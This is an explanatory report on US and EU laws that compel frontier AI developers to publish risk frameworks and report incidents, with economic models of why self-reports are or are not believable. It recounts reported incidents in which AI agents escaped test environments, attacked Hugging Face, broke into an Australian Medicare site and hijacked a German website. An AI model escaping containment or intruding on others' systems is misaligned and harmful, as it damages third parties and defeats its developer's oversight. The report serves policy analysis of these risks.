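# Laws that make frontier AI developers report their own risks and incidents

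## The three laws and the companies they bind

Three laws require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on the dangers of those models and on the accidents the models cause. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has placed comparable duties on model providers since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way of meeting them. The companies write these reports themselves, and some go on a public website while others go to a government office in confidence.

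A frontier model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can currently do. A developer trains the model by running a vast amount of arithmetic over text and other data, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs become useful. The developer discovers the model's abilities by testing, because nobody designs them one by one, and much of that testing happens while the model is still inside the company.

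A frontier AI developer may have a model for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. In the meantime, its engineers use the model on their own code, and its test teams check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. The developer keeps the logs of this work, while outside researchers usually get the finished product with the safeguards on and can read only their own exchanges with it.

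An incident in July 2026 shows how unevenly the evidence can be divided. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment when they found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News, 2026). Hugging Face could look for traces of an intruder on its own servers, but OpenAI had the records of the models' instructions and what they had tried beforehand. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes his claim that "the true extent of the company's legal violations" remains unknown because the company has not been open. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta also alleges that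 OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims, but if Bonta is right about the earlier signs, a developer can have the evidence before anyone else and still be slow to recognize what it shows.

### Whom the laws cover

All three laws use the amount of computing that went into training as the starting point for determining which companies they bind, on the theory that more computing tends to produce a more capable model. None of them measures danger directly.

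| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for the fuller duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
| Who receives the confidential reports | California Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the New York Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission |
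| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

A good AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them would need about 116 days of uninterrupted work to perform 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). They would pass the European threshold in under twelve days.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other modifications, as well as for the original training run, toward the threshold for a frontier model. It covers anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, so a company can become a "frontier developer" before it releases anything. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An AI laboratory that earns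 little itself can therefore qualify as large if it belongs to a rich group. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a short transparency report when they release a model and must report critical safety incidents, but they need not publish a safety framework or summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The developer knows best whether it has crossed the threshold, since no public register records how much computing a company has used on a training run. California's Legislature seems to have recognized this problem. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the aim of finding ones that people other than the developer can verify. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact.

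New York uses the same two thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, suggests that this limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restrains states from burdening interstate trade. The act exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

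The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it may argue that the model does not carry such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. The Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

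### Which dangers count

The California and New York laws are about "catastrophic risk", which is narrowly defined. In SB 53, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

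The term also excludes lawful activities of the federal government, falls in the value of a company's shares, and information from a model that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. Because the harm must come from one incident, damage that builds up across many small events, such as a million separate frauds, does not count unless someone can tie the events together. New York's wording is nearly the same, but according to Wiley's alert, it also requires a model's escape from control to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

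"Systemic risk" in the AI Act is a much wider concept. It covers risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and that significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. The Code of Practice makes it more specific by naming four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble California's list, but harmful manipulation has no counterpart there, so a company could have to give the AI Office an analysis of mass persuasion without having to give California one.

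### How the laws came about

California's first attempt went further than SB 53. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

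Newsom then turned to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's June 2025 report proposed a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to carry out SB 53, explains that AI changes so quickly that a government acting early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed, and that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, now works at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and another author has moved to the California office that receives reports under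 the law.

Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, exactly a year after the veto. The new law does not ban releasing a dangerous model. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, and the Legislature answered Newsom's earlier objection to that threshold only with a finding that smaller developers may pose significant risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. In another finding, the Legislature observed that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so the state needed reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

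New York's bill was similarly cut back within a few months. The version that legislators approved in June 2025 covered frontier models whose training had cost over $100 million in computing, along with "distilled" models, smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves had determined created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reached a compromise, and she signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that a second bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026, would rewrite it. According to MultiState's comparison, the rewrite removed the coverage of distilled models, the training-cost test and the prohibition on release. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting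 incidents than California's and added a filing in which large developers identify their main owners.

The prohibition would have relied on the developer's own judgement, so its removal may matter less than it seems. A company that wanted to release a model could have decided that the risk was not unreasonable. Still, without the prohibition, New York's law, like California's, works almost entirely through what companies disclose.

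Illinois has a similar framework, Senate Bill 315. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count Illinois and New York among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a general statute that sets duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. The Commission asked independent experts to draft a Code of Practice that would make those duties concrete. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk. The list of signatories that the Commission published that August included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The act still binds Meta, as it does every provider,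 and a company that does not sign the Code has to show in some other way that it complies.

### The federal attempts to override the state laws

In the United States, a federal statute could override, or preempt, the state laws. Under one of its clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Attempts to preempt state AI laws began before Newsom signed the act. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

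On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld certain federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House released a framework in March 2026 calling for a minimally burdensome national standard, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a statement on when federal rules implicitly displace a state's. As the outlet notes, none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, denies that a president or an agency can preempt state law at all. At the end of November, no court had yet ruled on the government's theory.

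Pressure has had some effect in other states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026 while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. In Utah, a bill much like SB 53 died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Congress has moved toward a federal law but has not passed one. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, grew out of a House draft that Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would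 also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard instead, so that more protective state laws would survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and her party takes control of both chambers in January.

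A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The breach began in a test that used an unreleased model, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents inside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

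At a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that companies cannot sensibly obey fifty different rules and need a single national one. He stressed the cost to smaller businesses. His argument has less force against these laws, because their thresholds exempt most small businesses and New York copied California's definitions. The conflicts he cited were between online safety laws that require age checks and laws that restrict the data needed for them. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the failed bill, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

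At the start of December 2026, neither the executive measures nor the bills in Congress had changed any duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both laws require the companies they bind to report on their own models. A developer can warn about a model, offer reassurance, or say nothing, and a legal duty may affect each of these differently. It is unclear whether a developer's report becomes more believable because a law requires it if nobody independent has checked it.

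## What makes a report from an interested party believable

People distrust AI developers' accounts of their own models for two opposite reasons. Some think the companies exaggerate the danger, because a frightening model sounds powerful and frightened legislators may write rules that hurt rivals. Others think the companies hide the danger, because disclosing it could drive away customers or delay a release.

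The exaggeration charge has a prominent champion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage, and Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* relates. A week later the company's chief executive replied at more length. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies below its revenue threshold, and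 that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. (The exemption is only partial, but very few startups train models on that scale.)

The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker thought this was making business difficult for AI companies, and that Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and favour their smaller competitors. He said the public distrusts AI because the industry has not yet delivered the benefits it promised.

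Baker's complaint and Sacks's are in some tension. If the warnings damage the whole industry's business, they also damage Anthropic's, which makes them harder to dismiss as a sales tactic. A company might still accept that harm if the resulting rules burdened its rivals more. Amodei's point about the exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 hurts startups, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's warnings are accurate.

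The best recent example of the concealment charge comes from Australia. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent assigned to look up public spending on medicines broke into a website holding statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no individual's records. OpenAI said it had noticed the activity in August while reviewing its models' behaviour, and had then been "validating and investigating the facts".

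Albanese complained that OpenAI reported the breach late. Nobody has shown a cover-up, and OpenAI found the breach and reported it. By its own account, OpenAI did not know about the breach until August, then said nothing for between ten days and six weeks. The Australian government had no way to tell how much of the delay came before OpenAI knew and how much came after.

### How far a statement should move a reader

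A developer can raise an alarm by saying that its system is dangerous, give a reassurance by saying that the system is safe enough, or stay silent. It can do all three in one document, for example by warning about a model's skill in biology, describing its hacking ability as manageable, and not mentioning its ability to persuade people. Sacks objects to alarms and Albanese objects to a silence, but a company with something to hide might prefer a false reassurance to either.

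To work out how much a statement should change anyone's mind, compare how often the developer would make it if the model were dangerous with how often it would make it if the model were safe. Dividing the one frequency by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then states:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives to danger before hearing a developer's statement, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the developer would be equally likely to make the statement whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement should not change the reader's odds, however alarming its wording.

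Suppose, using invented numbers, that one frontier model in ten is dangerous, and that under a voluntary regime developers issue warnings about 50% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds of danger from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 50% to 90%, or 0.56, which lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 6%.

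A law that compels developers to report might make them warn more often when there is danger and less often when there is none. Or it might frighten them into reporting anything doubtful, which is called defensive over-reporting.

| Invented regime | Warnings when dangerous | Warnings when safe | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
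| Voluntary | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% | 6% |
| Mandate that works | 70% | 5% | 14 | 61% | 3% |
| Mandate with over-reporting | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 20% | 2% |

Over-reporting catches the largest share of dangerous models, but each warning is less likely to be justified than under the voluntary regime. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, over-reporting developers would issue 450 warnings, of which 90 would be justified. The working mandate would produce 115 warnings, 70 of them justified. If a government office could examine only 100 of the reported models, picked at random, it could expect to find 61 dangerous ones under the working mandate, 36 under the voluntary regime and 20 under over-reporting. An office that could examine all 450 would do best under over-reporting, so the harm depends partly on how many reports the office can examine. Silence is most reassuring under over-reporting,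 because a developer that reports almost everything usually stays silent only when it has found nothing to report.

A developer's reassurance is stronger evidence of safety when developers are less likely to give one about a dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and developers call 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones safe enough. A reassurance then lowers the probability of danger only to 8.6%. If fear of a penalty led developers to call only 30% of dangerous models safe enough, a reassurance would lower it to 3.4%.

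The reader's prior also matters. A reader who initially thinks only one model in a hundred is dangerous should put the chance that a model is dangerous at about 5% after its developer voluntarily warns about it, compared with 36% for the reader in the example. Two people can therefore agree about how honest a developer is and still disagree about whether its warning calls for action.

Nobody knows how often developers make a given report when a model is dangerous compared with when it is safe, because there is no independent count of dangerous models to check their reports against. Economists have, however, worked out which circumstances should make the two frequencies differ.

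### Talk that costs nothing

A developer's report is hardest to believe when the developer can say anything, faces no penalty for lying and can't be checked. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who has private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The two want somewhat different actions, and each knows what the other wants. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

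Suppose a model's danger lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants precautions exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the developer wants them 0.1 laxer, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the developer expected the regulator to believe a precise number, it would always understate the danger, so the regulator would not believe it.

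Two vague messages can still be credible, though. The developer says "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The regulator responds to "low" with precautions of 0.35, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 0.85. A developer whose model sits exactly at 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6, halfway between the two responses, so it does not prefer either message. Below 0.7 the developer prefers to say "low", and above it "high". With a disagreement of this size, a third message would not be credible, and if the disagreement reached 0.25, the messages would carry no information.

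"High" places the model in the top 30% of the scale, while "low" could mean anywhere in the bottom 70%, so an admission against the developer's interest is more precise than a reassurance. If the developer instead wants precautions that are 0.1 stricter than the regulator does, as Sacks suspects of Anthropic, "low" becomes the more precise message, because it means below 0.3 and "high" could mean anything above that. A reader who cannot tell which way a developer leans does not know which of its messages to discount, and so is worse off than a reader who is sure of the direction.

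When the speaker and listener want the same thing, cheap talk can convey everything, and when their interests are directly opposed it conveys nothing, which economists call babbling (MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*). Developers are somewhere in between. They don't want a customer to build a biological weapon with their model, but they may be reluctant to publicise a lapse in their own security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly concludes that incident reporting may work better for risks that the reporters themselves want to reduce, or when the law gives reporters some protection.

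### When silence is bad news

Suppose a developer can withhold results but cannot lie, because anyone can verify what it discloses. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both studied this kind of disclosure in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes an equilibrium in which buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

Suppose a test rates a model's danger from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), each score is equally likely, and every developer has run the test. If readers assumed that a silent developer had an average model, they would assign it 2.5. Developers with a 1 or a 2 would then publish, because their scores are better than that. Readers would realise that only developers with a 3 or a 4 were staying silent and would assign them 3.5, so developers with a 3 would publish too. Only developers with a 4 would then be silent, and readers could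 infer their score. Economists call this process unravelling. When it is complete, a law that compels disclosure gives readers no new information.

Readers' suspicion of silence rarely pushes every developer to publish, because that requires readers who know that a developer has a result, can check it, and draw the right conclusion when it is withheld. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that one reason managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business is that outsiders do not know whether they have any. Suppose four of eight developers never ran a test, and the other four scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, where lower is better. If the developers with a 1 and a 2 publish, the silent six are the four untested developers, whose expected score is 2.5, and the developers with a 3 and a 4. Readers who cannot tell these six apart should assign each a score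 of about 2.8. The developer with a 3 therefore gains by staying silent, and the developer with a 4 gains more.

Frontier AI fits Dye's assumption well, since outsiders do not know which tests a company has run on an unreleased model or what its logs contain. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for about the first two months. A reader who took its silence during that time as a sign of bad news would have been right that something had happened, but wrong to think the company was hiding it.

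A developer may also choose to remain ignorant of its risks. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) asks whether sellers will test too little or too much when testing and reporting cost them money. Legal liability can lead firms to test too little. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, argues that firms and insurers worried about lawsuits may turn to lawyers before safety engineers, and that they bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. According to the study, there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to expect AI to be different. A law that required developers to disclose their findings but not to investigate could make this worse.

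### Lies, confessions and false alarms

In practice a developer can lie, at some cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model with a cost that rises with the size of the lie. The cost might come from an audit that catches the lie and leads to a penalty, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. With no cost, the model becomes cheap talk again, and with a very high one, senders come close to telling the truth.

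In between, almost every sender exaggerates. If developers want to look safe, nearly all of them will describe their models as a little safer than they are, and sensible readers will discount every claim, including an honest developer's accurate report. Kartik also finds that senders with the least flattering facts still reveal them through their messages, while those with the most flattering facts all make the strongest claims available. For frontier models, that would mean readers could identify the most dangerous ones but could not tell an excellent safety record from a fairly good one.

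A ban on lying also allows vagueness. A developer can say that it "believes the remaining risk is acceptable", and this would be hard to prove false. Kartik extends his model to senders who can be vague or silent without penalty, and readers can still learn something because they are suspicious of vagueness. But their suspicion helps only if they know that the sender had something more precise to say, which was also the problem with silence.

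Some reports amount to a confession. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a person who has done something harmful and can either report it or hope to escape notice. Let *p* be the probability that the authority examines someone who has not reported, *s* the penalty if it examines them, and *r* the penalty for someone who reports. A risk-neutral person will report only if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*. With a 10% chance of examination and a $1 million penalty, that person will report only if the penalty for reporting is $100,000 or less, so nobody will report if it is also $1 million.

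The authority can set the penalty for people who confess, *r*, equal to the probability of examination, *p*, times the penalty for people caught without confessing, *s*. This deters the harmful act as strongly as before and saves the expense of examining people who confess. But in Kaplow and Shavell's solution the best value of *p* is never zero, because a person who faces no risk of examination has no reason to accept even a small penalty.

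The model rests on two assumptions that are optimistic for AI developers. The first is that people know what they have done and an examination always finds the truth, but neither is certain when an AI model causes harm by acting on its own. The second is that the authority controls all the consequences of confessing. A developer that reports an incident may also face bad publicity and private lawsuits, which a regulator cannot waive, so the regulator can only reduce its own penalties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbor" rules of this kind, under which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it gets a reduced penalty or immunity, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

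Penalizing silence is risky too, because it can make reports less informative. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) studies banks that must report suspicious transactions to the government and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. It assumes that a short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, that the government fines banks for missed reports but never for needless ones, that the bank is never certain whether a transaction is criminal, that it must spend money on monitoring before it can report, and that nobody can later reconstruct what it knew at the time. Under these assumptions, a higher fine leads the bank to report transactions that are less suspicious. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports every transaction, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none.

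The same thing could happen with dangerous models. Suppose again, with invented figures, that one in ten models is dangerous and that a developer's test is right 80% of the time. A model that fails the test then has a 31% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has a 2.7% chance. Suppose also that each report costs the developer $100,000 in staff time and embarrassment. The developer will report models that fail if the penalty for not reporting a dangerous model, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds about $325,000. Above $3.7 million, it will also report models that pass. Every model then comes with a warning, so a warning no longer tells readers whether a model is more likely to be dangerous than the original 10%.

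Takáts found this consistent with the American data then available. Fines on banks and the number of reports had risen, while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen even though estimates of its volume were stable. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. Later evidence is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

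### What a compelled report needs

Five conditions follow from these models.

The developer must have a duty to look. Otherwise silence can always mean that it never ran the test, and Dye's result holds.

A reporting law must also have a clear trigger, a description of the events and findings that companies must report. This leaves companies less room to omit inconvenient facts or to file unnecessary reports to protect themselves. Proposals do not always meet this standard. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls for clear triggers in the EU's reporting rules and gives "any unwanted harm to legal rights" as an example. A cautious company could read that phrase to cover almost any chatbot mistake, and might report too much as a result.

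Developers must also face a penalty for lying, which Kartik's model shows is what distinguishes a report from cheap talk. Ideally the penalty would apply to false alarms as well as false reassurances, since a law that punishes only understatement gives developers the same incentive to over-report as the banks in Takáts's model. It should not be so heavy that an honest misjudgement ruins a developer, because developers would respond by writing vague reports.

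Penalties matter only if developers might be caught. Catching them requires another source of evidence, such as an inspector, an employee, a victim, or an incident database that outsiders maintain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests that governments support such databases and use them to cross-check industry reports.

Finally, somebody competent must read the report. These models all assume a reader who understands the sender's incentives and adjusts for them. A reader who takes every reassurance at face value rewards exaggeration. An office with 450 warnings and enough staff to examine only 100 has to guess which ones matter.

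### Whether a mandate is enough

The argument that a legal duty can by itself supply most of what makes a report believable starts with the developer's lack of choice. When a developer warns voluntarily, critics can ask what it hopes to gain by warning at that moment. A warning on a compulsory form is weaker evidence of a publicity campaign, because the developer did not choose when to report. If every covered developer has to assess the same risks, readers also know that an assessment should exist, and they have reason to be suspicious if it is missing, as Milgrom described.

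A mandate also creates a written record, which a court or regulator could later use against the developer. Any later accident, lawsuit or resignation could expose a false statement. If the chance of exposure were 10% each year, it would be 41% over five years. For a company that hopes to sell to governments and banks, the loss of trust could cost far more than any fine. But exposure is far from certain, because outsiders can hardly confirm a report's accuracy without access to the company.

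This argument is persuasive about outright lies, particularly lies about facts a company has written down. It is much weaker for omissions, because a developer that never looked for a problem, or that decided an event fell outside the definition, has created no false record for anyone to expose.

SB 53 leaves room for that kind of silence. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, and moved assessments of the risks from internal use out of public view and into confidential summaries for the state. The amendments also excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, which is about $1 million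 every eight minutes.

The Hugging Face breach exposed the gap in the definition. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped, and that nobody in government can say how often other companies have had such escapes and kept quiet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the public has since learned of intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, and of a previously undisclosed incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. By its account, the act did not cover those either. A spokesperson for Newsom told the site that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". It may well be updated, but until then, the absence of an incident report is little evidence that no such event occurred.

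Developers have volunteered few checks on themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. Scores for openness about test results ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic the highest. All 12 scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This does not prove that any company has suppressed a finding, but when no evaluator contradicts a company's report, readers cannot assume that evaluators were free to do so.

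## What developers must publish about their models

SB 53 requires companies to publish two kinds of document. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website, explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. Every frontier developer, regardless of size, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. Readers can compare the promises in a large developer's framework with its account of what it did with a particular model.

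### Ten subjects and no standards

The rules for both documents are in section 22757.12 of the act. There the California Legislature listed ten subjects, and a large frontier developer has to describe how it approaches each of them:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
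3. applying safeguards that reflect the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what prompts an update and how the company decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft;
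8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. governing itself so that its staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The Legislature set no standard for any of these subjects. The act does not fix the level of biological skill at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, name a test that every company must run, or say how often a company must bring in outsiders. A company can cover the fifth subject by saying that it uses third parties when it sees fit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, comes close to this. In it, the company says that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", possibly including independent evaluators, without committing to do so.

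The developer must also comply with its framework, so the promises it makes there are legally binding. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that raises a novice's success rate in a dangerous laboratory procedure by more than 20 percentage points. Releasing a model that raised the rate by 25 points would then break the law. If the developer had promised only to consider whether further safeguards were appropriate, it could release almost any model. Precise promises expose a company to penalties, and the act does not reward companies for making them. Even when a promise is precise, it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

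The design is defensible because in 2025 there was no agreed test for most dangerous abilities, and a number written into the statute might have been obsolete before the law took effect. But in November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices that California had to make. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted that the act holds developers to their own commitments, but complained that it offers no systematic way to verify that they keep them.

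A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material", so the company initially decides whether a change qualifies.

### The report that comes with a model

The basic transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. A developer below the $500 million revenue threshold doesn't have to publish more than this, so it can lawfully release a model trained on more than 10^26 operations without publishing anything about whether the model is dangerous.

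A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may report that no third-party evaluators took part. The act does not specify how long or detailed the summaries must be. It encourages but does not require companies to match or exceed industry best practice.

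Before SB 53, the leading companies already published system cards, long documents that describe a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. The law lets a company put the required information in a system card instead of writing a separate report, so a company whose system cards were already thorough may not have had to change anything.

That concession is least useful to a company that skips the system card. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Breaking that commitment had no legal consequence at the time. Since January 2026, a large developer that released a covered model in the same way would be breaking the law.

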